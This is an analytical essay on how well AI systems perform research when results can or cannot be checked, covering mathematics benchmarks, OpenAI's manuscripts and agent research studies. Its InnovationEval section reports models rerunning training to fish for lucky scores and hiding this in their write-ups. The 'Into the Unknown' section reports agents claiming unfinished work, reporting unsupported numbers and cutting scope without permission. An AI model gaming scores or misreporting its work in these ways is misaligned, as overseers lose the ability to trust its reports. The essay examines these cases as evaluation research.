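The intuition that solutions are easier to check than to produce may come from a biased selection of problems. Computer scientists often illustrate it with the class NP, which roughly consists of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Many of these problems seem far harder to solve than to check, but the class excludes problems that are hard to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

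Defenders of the principle reply that nobody has to accept every possible program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high, and gets one so close to six inches that no one can measure the difference, can ask for a higher pile. Similarly, a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or ask for a proof that it does.

This reply is weaker when the supplier has a reason to hide a fault. To be sure that a program has no security flaws, a reviewer has to consider every way of attacking it, while an attacker needs only one. Defenders of the reply answer that once someone points out a flaw, others can usually confirm it, so AI systems could do the searching. DeepSeek's grader and checking model divide the work this way. But repairing every reported flaw doesn't prove that none remain. There are no known examples of flaws that nobody can confirm, but that isn't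 very reassuring, since people would have trouble recognising one.

Some research work fits the defenders' view. Once someone points out an arithmetic error or a misquoted source, others can usually confirm it, and researchers can make their work easier to check by supplying code, data and a record of what they did. But a reviewer can't always ask for a clearer result, because the data may support only a small or uncertain effect. Claiming that nothing else explains a result is also like claiming that a program has no flaws, because it rules out explanations that nobody has thought of.

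Research resembles the hard cases even more when it is used as a training task. The Llama model learned to refuse requests because training reinforced the answers that its judge overrated. This had much the same effect as an adversary looking for the judge's weak points, though the model didn't need any intention to deceive. Training a model on research reports would also reinforce whatever its judge overrated, and the resulting faults would be much harder for a human reader to notice than a refusal.

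Searching for faults is therefore a promising way to grade the parts of research where others can confirm a fault, such as a derivation or a statistical analysis. It is much less useful for judging the choice of research question, because two experts can find no mistake in a proposal and still disagree about whether it is worth a year of work.

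## Research problems that come with a score

Some research questions come with a clear way to score the answers. Anyone can time a program to see whether it is faster, and Lean can check the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. These problems help show whether AI does badly at research because the work is new or because nobody can check it quickly. If novelty were the main obstacle, AI would do badly even on research that comes with a score.

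### AlphaEvolve's search for better programs

Google's AlphaEvolve starts with a program that solves a problem, perhaps badly, and a second program that scores solutions. A language model proposes changes to the first program, and the scoring program tests each changed version. AlphaEvolve keeps the versions that do well and gives some of them to the language model as input for the next changes. The programs improve without any change to the language model itself.

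One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If we treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 matrices and use his method at both levels, we need 7 × 7 = 49. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a 48-multiplication method for matrices of complex numbers. A computer can confirm that the method works by working through the algebra.

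Wei points out that a system practising on an unsolved problem doesn't need to do well on others, because the practice problem is the one somebody wants solved. So it doesn't matter here if the system does well only on the problems it practised on, which is what developers usually worry about. The 48-step method would be just as useful if AlphaEvolve failed at everything else. Each open question comes up only once, which is one obstacle to learning from research. A score removes that obstacle, because AlphaEvolve can attempt the same question thousands of times before anyone knows the answer.

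### Anthropic's two experiments

Anthropic runs a similar test on every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The company reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

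Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster, and describes Claude as superhuman at this part of research. But the estimate doesn't show how much faster the researcher could make the code in a month. The result also depends on how slow the code was initially. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains large commercial models, so it probably has much less room for improvement.

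Anthropic's other experiment was closer to a research project. Agents built on Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem that people may face if AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak model does by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

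(score with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They also had much more time, 800 hours in total, compared with about 80 for two people working a normal week. The computing cost about $18,000.

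Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The failure to transfer cleanly matters more here than it would for AlphaEvolve, because a way of supervising models is useful only if it works on models outside the experiment, while a matrix method is useful wherever people multiply matrices of that kind. Wei's point about generalisation therefore applies only when the scored problem is the real problem, and the agents were scored on a smaller stand-in.

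### Open problems in mathematics

A proved theorem doesn't have this transfer problem, but scoring mathematics is harder than timing a program. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object, such as a graph or a hexagon, for a program to test. When a problem does ask for an object, that object may not exist. The makers of one benchmark of such problems estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable.

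Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark therefore requires models to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult ones that were still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with no internet access and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A program designed to resist cheating checks that the model has proved or disproved exactly the stated conjecture without adding assumptions.

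The fixed rules address a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about the evidence for AI's mathematical ability. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They also often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results in September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one with a proof that cost $247 and the other with a counterexample that cost $218. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

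Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets and more attempts, which don't count towards its score. The model solved two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, and solved three others at least once. It also tried most of the remaining problems, making 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them. If all 172 attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 2%. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

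The score may understate the model's mathematical ability, because the model has to translate its argument into Lean as well as find it. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture earlier in the year took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that was only cited in the original.

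A new proof doesn't necessarily contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to familiar techniques. Even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. Lean can't distinguish such a proof from one that opens up a new subject, so experts still have to judge its originality.

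Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by a model it had not released. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of using ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the problems in full and special cases of another 27%.

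Unlike most such announcements, this one included the number of problems attempted. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore produced a full or partial result on about 9% of them, and a claimed full solution to about 6%. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, the total computing time per result was about 11 times the three hours that OpenAI gives.

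The evidence is much stronger for some results than for others. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, or about 156, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) puts the share at about a third. People have to check the other results by reading them. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

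Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and repaired 14 more. Unchecked results are riskier when other results depend on them. For example, one manuscript claims to settle whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results in the release, which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed.

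Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model didn't solve, because the total alone doesn't show what kinds of problem it fails on.

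The most striking of the checked results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics, states that every zero other than those at the negative even integers has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that these other zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, but they could rule out only narrowing slivers at its edges. The new proof rules out any with a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The Lean version states the theorem in nine lines using the standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for mistranslation. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so an extraordinary result need not depend on a wholly new theory.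 OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure for this result, so the three-hour average is a poor guide to the resources it required.

The model may also have generated some of the problems itself. Several mathematicians suggested this, according to Infobae, because certain questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the release would be some evidence that a model can find questions that interest experts. The strength of that evidence would depend on how many dull questions the model also generated and who discarded them.

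### What independent reviewers found

Even a Lean proof needs human review to confirm that it proves the announced result. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, people who read the paper to understand the verified proof are studying a different one.

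A formal statement can also be correct but weaker than the problem it appears to solve. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for proving both that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, a minimum energy above its lowest state. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the official problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. The blogger is a severe critic of the announcement, but a flawless Lean proof wouldn't answer this objection, because it is about the wording of the theorem.

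OpenAI had asked a group of physicists to assess the work. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, on the same blog, says they mainly checked that the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language. That check is useful, but it doesn't show how important the theorem is.

OpenAI arranged a different kind of review for a computer science result announced on the same day. Its model produced a proof that, if correct, refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that certain logic puzzles have no fast general solution. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will examine the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Impagliazzo and Paturi are well placed to judge whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis they had in mind.

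The share of mathematics that Lean can check is growing quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in September, and that the company says it can now do the same in 30 hours. Experts accepted the September translation. If such translation becomes routine, new proofs written in prose will be automatically checkable, and mathematicians can spend more time on the statements and on what the proofs mean.

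### InnovationEval

A score has not been enough for AI to perform strongly in machine-learning research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can discover a technique as good as one from a recent paper it has not seen. The paper used in this test introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and no internet access, and asked them to develop a new method that scored better.

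GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from reruns that Epoch AI excluded. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the legitimate part of the method achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

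Both models nevertheless reported better results. After struggling to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Both had identified this in their reasoning as a way to inflate the score falsely. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking but can't tell whether it was deliberate cheating or confusion.

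Averaging repeated runs gives a more accurate result than reporting the best one. Suppose a technique has no effect, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, while the average of all ten will usually be within 0.6 points of the true score. The models had a clear metric, but they could score higher on it by reporting their luckiest run.

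Epoch AI later tested newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, which suggests that models had difficulty implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

These results come from one task, and the comparison is demanding because researchers publish methods that worked. SDPO therefore represents a success rather than what a typical team would find with the same budget. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

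### Why some searches succeed

The five projects differ in several ways at once.

| Project | What a trial involves | Noise in the score | Standard of comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Checking some algebra | None | Strassen's method, 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications |
| Anthropic's speed-up test | Timing a small training program | Small beside the gain | The starting code | About 52 times faster |
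| Anthropic's weak supervision | Experiments on smaller models | Probably small beside the gain | Two researchers for a week | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Checking a proof in Lean | None | Problems that mathematicians left open | 2 of 68 |
| InnovationEval | Training a model | Enough for reruns to raise the score | A successful published method | 15% of its gain at best |

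Trials that take little compute clearly help. AlphaEvolve can discard thousands of bad ideas because each one takes little compute to test. If one training run in InnovationEval took 50 hours of processor time, the whole budget would allow only 60 runs. But compute per trial can't be the full explanation, because the weak-supervision agents also had to run experiments with AI models, and they succeeded for about $18,000.

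Noise matters more when the possible gain is small. A few runs are enough to tell a 52-fold speed-up from no speed-up, but variation between runs can easily hide a gain of one or two points. Repetition can solve this if each run takes little compute. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, with each solution run 200 times. Averaging over those runs reduces the random error to about a fourteenth of that in a single run.

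The contest also shows that a reliable score doesn't by itself lead a model to new ideas. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments to an existing solution, such as cutting training length by 7% to 14%. A Fable model went further and changed a better solution that the other two had been unable to improve.

How far a solution is from known methods probably matters too. A model can speed up code by combining familiar tricks, whereas InnovationEval requires a technique that nobody has described to the model. But GPT-6 Astra failed to match SDPO even when it knew the method, which suggests that novelty isn't the whole explanation. The room left for improvement may matter as much. Anthropic's test started from code that a person could make 4 times faster in a day, while InnovationEval started from a method that was already hard to beat.

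Wei's conditions for an easily checked task fit these results fairly well. The speed-up test has a quick, precise and graded score, and it produced the largest gains. The Erdős problems have a precise score but no partial credit. InnovationEval has an objective score that is slow and noisy, so its results are consistent with verifier's law, and they show that a research problem can have a clear metric and still be hard to learn from. Different people designed these projects, with different budgets and models, so the pattern is suggestive at best. A better test would give the same agents the same machine-learning problem, once with repeated runs that use little compute and once with single runs that use a lot.

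### Answers and understanding

Even if AI correctly answered every problem with a score, people would still disagree about whether that achieved the aim of research. Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that mathematicians need to ask philosophical questions about their goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

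In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) discusses a thought experiment of Tao's in which an AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness. The treatment passes a phase 3 trial, the large test on patients that usually comes before approval, but nobody understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking the treatment. His critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would of course want it.

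Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks people who defend understanding lose this argument when they treat it as a state of mind separate from the result, because understanding then looks like a luxury compared with a cure. She is more concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. Tao's example depends on the possibility that the system passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. If a claim fails and its authors can't explain it, nobody can tell what it was based on or what else might be wrong.

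This is a good argument in medicine and machine learning, where a score can be high for the wrong reason. Researchers discovered the inflation in InnovationEval's results by examining how the models had obtained them. The argument is weaker for a Lean proof of a clearly stated theorem, because a false proof has very little to exploit. The zeta function result already removes an assumption from many other theorems, and mathematicians can use it this way without following all 199 pages.

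But mathematicians also want proofs for what they reveal about other problems. Hullman quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who measured success by whether the work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts do badly by that standard. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

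OpenAI has promised clearer papers and money for workshops on understanding major results. AI may well help with the explanations, though an explanation is much harder to score than a proof. The 199-page proof rules out zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8, but the Riemann hypothesis requires ruling out all those above 1/2. The Lean certificate doesn't show whether the same method can go further, so mathematicians will have to understand the proof to find out.

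## Research judged by experts and by the laboratories themselves

Few research questions have answers that can be checked automatically. Researchers have therefore asked experts to set the standard for papers that agents write, while OpenAI and Anthropic have analysed the work their own staff give to agents. No agent met the experts' standard in the outside tests, but success rates in the companies' records doubled or tripled within months.

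### Two unpublished questions

Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about AI research rest partly on a study they ran with a large team, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents the central questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agents therefore could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would any conference submission.

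Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. In two NeurIPS experiments, two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model expects, for a kind of model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for graphics processors, web access and six days. The researchers added the sixth day after both agents handed in drafts rated as weak rejects in the agents' own reviews.

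The experts rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the second paper 1 out of 6. They found the data and experiments poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the prose hard to follow. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no such signal could work.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed help with only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

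The agents' early ideas were also reasonable. Both reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own, and both found some minor results interesting. For example, training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not. The agents mainly had difficulty deciding what evidence would settle a question and what to do when an experiment failed.

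### Where the projects went wrong

The logs show that the agents dropped good ideas too soon. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small synthetic or hand-assembled dataset, and moved on to something weaker when the test failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours and never tried the other two.

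Small experiments often miss real effects, so a researcher who drops an idea after one failed test may be discarding a correct one. Suppose three ideas are all correct, but each quick test has only a 20% chance of detecting the effect. The researcher will drop all three about half the time (0.8³, or 51%), and may then report that none of them works.

The agents could get plenty of criticism by sending drafts to several AI reviewing tools, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds of revision, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later raised. The agents sometimes ran the additional experiments that reviewers requested, but mostly they narrowed their claims and added caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

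If AI reviewers can recognise bad research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in training. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews also mixed serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. A useful reward would have to give the serious faults more weight.

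Other failures had little to do with the difficulty of judging research. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, one agent spent $1,130 and the other $1,235, each less than half of its budget. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. A program can count pages, so the agents failed at a checkable part of the task as well as the open-ended parts.

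Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, whereas the models in InnovationEval repeated training runs until they got a lucky score. This may be because the agents' two projects had no running score to inflate, but two projects are too few to confirm that.

### How much two rejections can show

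Reviewers who know that an AI system wrote a paper may judge it more harshly, and authors who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. Neither bias is likely to have changed the verdicts, because the scores were far below acceptance and the agents reached the same verdicts in their own reviews. The team also included people with different expectations, Toner among them. Before seeing any results, 12 of the collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, with a median of 30%.

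The choice of model and agent software doesn't seem to explain the result either. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Although the original authors had worked on their questions for months, a longer deadline alone would probably not have helped the agents much, because they stopped with money and hours left.

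The use of only two questions is a more serious limit. Both came from ambitious papers aimed at a top conference, and agents might do better on research that needs less originality. Newer models might also do better.

### Fifteen follow-up papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that gave agents less freedom. Ten scientists, nearly all with present or past posts at US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from quantum computing to materials science. Each follow-up needed only computer experiments. For some, the goal was a better method, such as one that needs fewer samples. About half were exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its results become useless.

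The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet, so the scientists had already chosen the question and described what would count as an answer. The agents had to design and run the experiments and write the paper. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if the work was unfinished.

Lee and colleagues turned the conditions into rubrics with three parts:

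- Integrity covers whether the paper's claims match the code and the records of the experiments.
- Completeness covers whether the agent handed in everything the task required.
- Sufficiency covers whether the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

A submission was valid only if it met every criterion in all three parts. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and none of their 135 submissions was valid. Of these, 114 failed on integrity. The 21 that passed on integrity came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (six) and Claude Opus 5.5 (four).

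In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some submissions had more than one of these faults, and the faults need not be deliberate. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the same submissions, the integrity criteria include whether each reported value can be traced to a recorded output. A number copied from the wrong file would fail that test, and so would an invented one.

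An agent can mislead itself, as Claude Fable 5 did in one project. It planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out one of the settings for all four. It then wrote a second program to check that every run had finished. This program took its list of runs from the first, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

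Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found overly lenient checking in 58. In 34, the agent identified a missed requirement but reported the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method missed its data-efficiency target and did worse on three further materials, then wrote the paper. In 21, the agent cut the scope of the work without permission.

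Longer runs did not produce better papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically worked for 19.5 hours and met 52% of the criteria for completeness and sufficiency, while GPT-5.6 Sol typically worked for 2.9 hours and met 75%. Nor did the same agent clearly do better on the problems it spent more time on.

### Experts' standards and an AI judge

Scientists set the conditions and edited the rubrics, but an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded the submissions. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents being graded, and it came first. It graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the gradings agreed.

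Lee and colleagues checked the judge by asking the scientists who wrote the original papers to review three AI-written follow-ups each. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. Of the criticisms that the rubrics covered, it agreed with 83% of those about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality and impact. But every paper reviewed fell short, so the comparison can't show whether the judge would recognise a success.

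The count of 114 is also less certain than it looks. In a separate test, the judge graded 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for only 86.5% of them. The scientists' reviews don't resolve this uncertainty, because they assessed finished papers, and most integrity faults show up only in the code and logs.

The finding that no submission was valid is more secure, but it depends on a very strict standard. If a rubric had 50 independent criteria and a submission had a 98% chance of meeting each one, it would have only a 36% chance of meeting them all. Many of the criteria also concern paperwork. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate.

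Even with integrity and missing files set aside, no submission met all the scientist's conditions for success. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of those conditions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on four of the 15 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on three each.

The judge did worst on the qualities that are hardest to write into a rubric. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work motivated the new method. The judge had rated the paper's use of earlier work as substantive because the paper compared its method with several others, but those comparisons did not explain why the method took the form it did.

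AI judges can be much more favourable when they compare agents' papers with people's. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a 12-week project in which nearly a thousand agents produced 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. In a blind comparison of 202 of these studies with recent papers by people, two AI judges gave the agents' studies 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the people's papers 7.00.

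The agents in that project attached their code and reran one another's experiments, which may have made their work more reliable than the submissions to *Into the Unknown*. But the high marks for rigour would be more convincing if experts had checked them. The same judges scored the human papers higher for novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04). People had set the general directions, and the agents often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests within them.

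### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI and Anthropic can observe far more research than any outside test covers, because their staff use agents every day. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

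The rates vary greatly by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without help | Source |
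|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | iXBT |
| Communication | 69% | TechRadar |
| Analysis | 58% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | iXBT |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25% | OpenAI |

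How easily a task can be checked is a poor predictor of this order. Monitoring fits well enough, since the logs usually show whether a run has failed. But the code that serves a model ranks last, even though software tests and timings can check much of it. Communication has no answer key, yet its success rate is almost three times that of serving code.

Difficulty probably explains much of this. Wei's law is most plausible for tasks of similar difficulty, and these tasks differ. Summarising an experiment for a colleague is familiar writing, whereas serving code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on specialised hardware. Serving code may also be slow to check thoroughly. DeepSeek blamed slow checking for its model's small gains in repairing real software.

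Checks also make failures easier to see. If an agent truly succeeds at a share s of its tasks, and a share u of its failures go unnoticed, its measured success rate is

s + (1 − s)u

Suppose an agent succeeds at 25% of its tasks in each of two kinds of work. If tests catch every failure in the first kind, its measured success rate is 25%. If readers miss 60% of the failures in the second kind, its measured success rate is 70%. Some of the gap between code and communication could therefore come from unnoticed mistakes in summaries.

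The success rate for monitoring may be misleadingly high for a different reason. If nothing goes wrong during most checks, an agent that always reports a healthy run will usually be right. A monitoring agent's usefulness depends on how often it catches the rare failures, and it can miss them and still have a high overall success rate.

### How tasks and scoring affect the trend

The rise from 23% to 46% could also reflect a change in what researchers ask agents to do. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, and never improves. If monitoring grows from 10% to 65% of its work, its overall success rate rises from 24% to 46%.

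In an earlier report under the same title, from September, OpenAI found that agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January, but that monitoring and technical help, which have the highest success rates, had grown notably by August. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, however, which would make the rise in success rates look too small. iXBT reports that OpenAI warns about changes in the mix of tasks.

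A shift as extreme as the one in the example is unlikely to have happened within tasks of the same length, so better agents probably account for much of the rise. The size of the improvement is less certain, but comparing success rates for the same kind of task in March and October would remove much of the uncertainty.

For its September report, OpenAI estimated success by having an AI agent classify the outcome of each task and leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, they are least informative about the most open-ended work, because those tasks are the least likely to have a clear outcome. OpenAI also reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

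High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers. iXBT reports that in November, researchers working on safety or the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff still considered themselves better than agents at choosing promising directions, but one doubted that this would last long.

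Researchers value the agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Staff were also asked, in separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how many of its people they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the people. These answers are good evidence that agents save a lot of work, but weaker evidence about their research judgement, because an assistant that only runs experiments could be just as valuable.

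### Anthropic's sessions and next steps

Anthropic reported an even faster rise. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions, a term the company uses broadly, rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026.

A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. Corrections are useful evidence because they come from people who know the work. But users don't correct faults they overlook, and those who have learned which requests to avoid will have fewer failures. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can also change the success rates in the short term.

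Anthropic's other measurement comes closer to testing research judgement. The company found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

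Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because the comparisons used moments selected because the researcher had chosen badly, these results do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If a model and a researcher each chose well 80% of the time, independently of each other, the model would still choose well at 80% of the selected moments and would win most of the comparisons.

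Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choice only as a fixed standard for comparing models. By that standard, the models appear to have improved modestly. The 13-point rise is probably not due to chance alone, because with 129 moments each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

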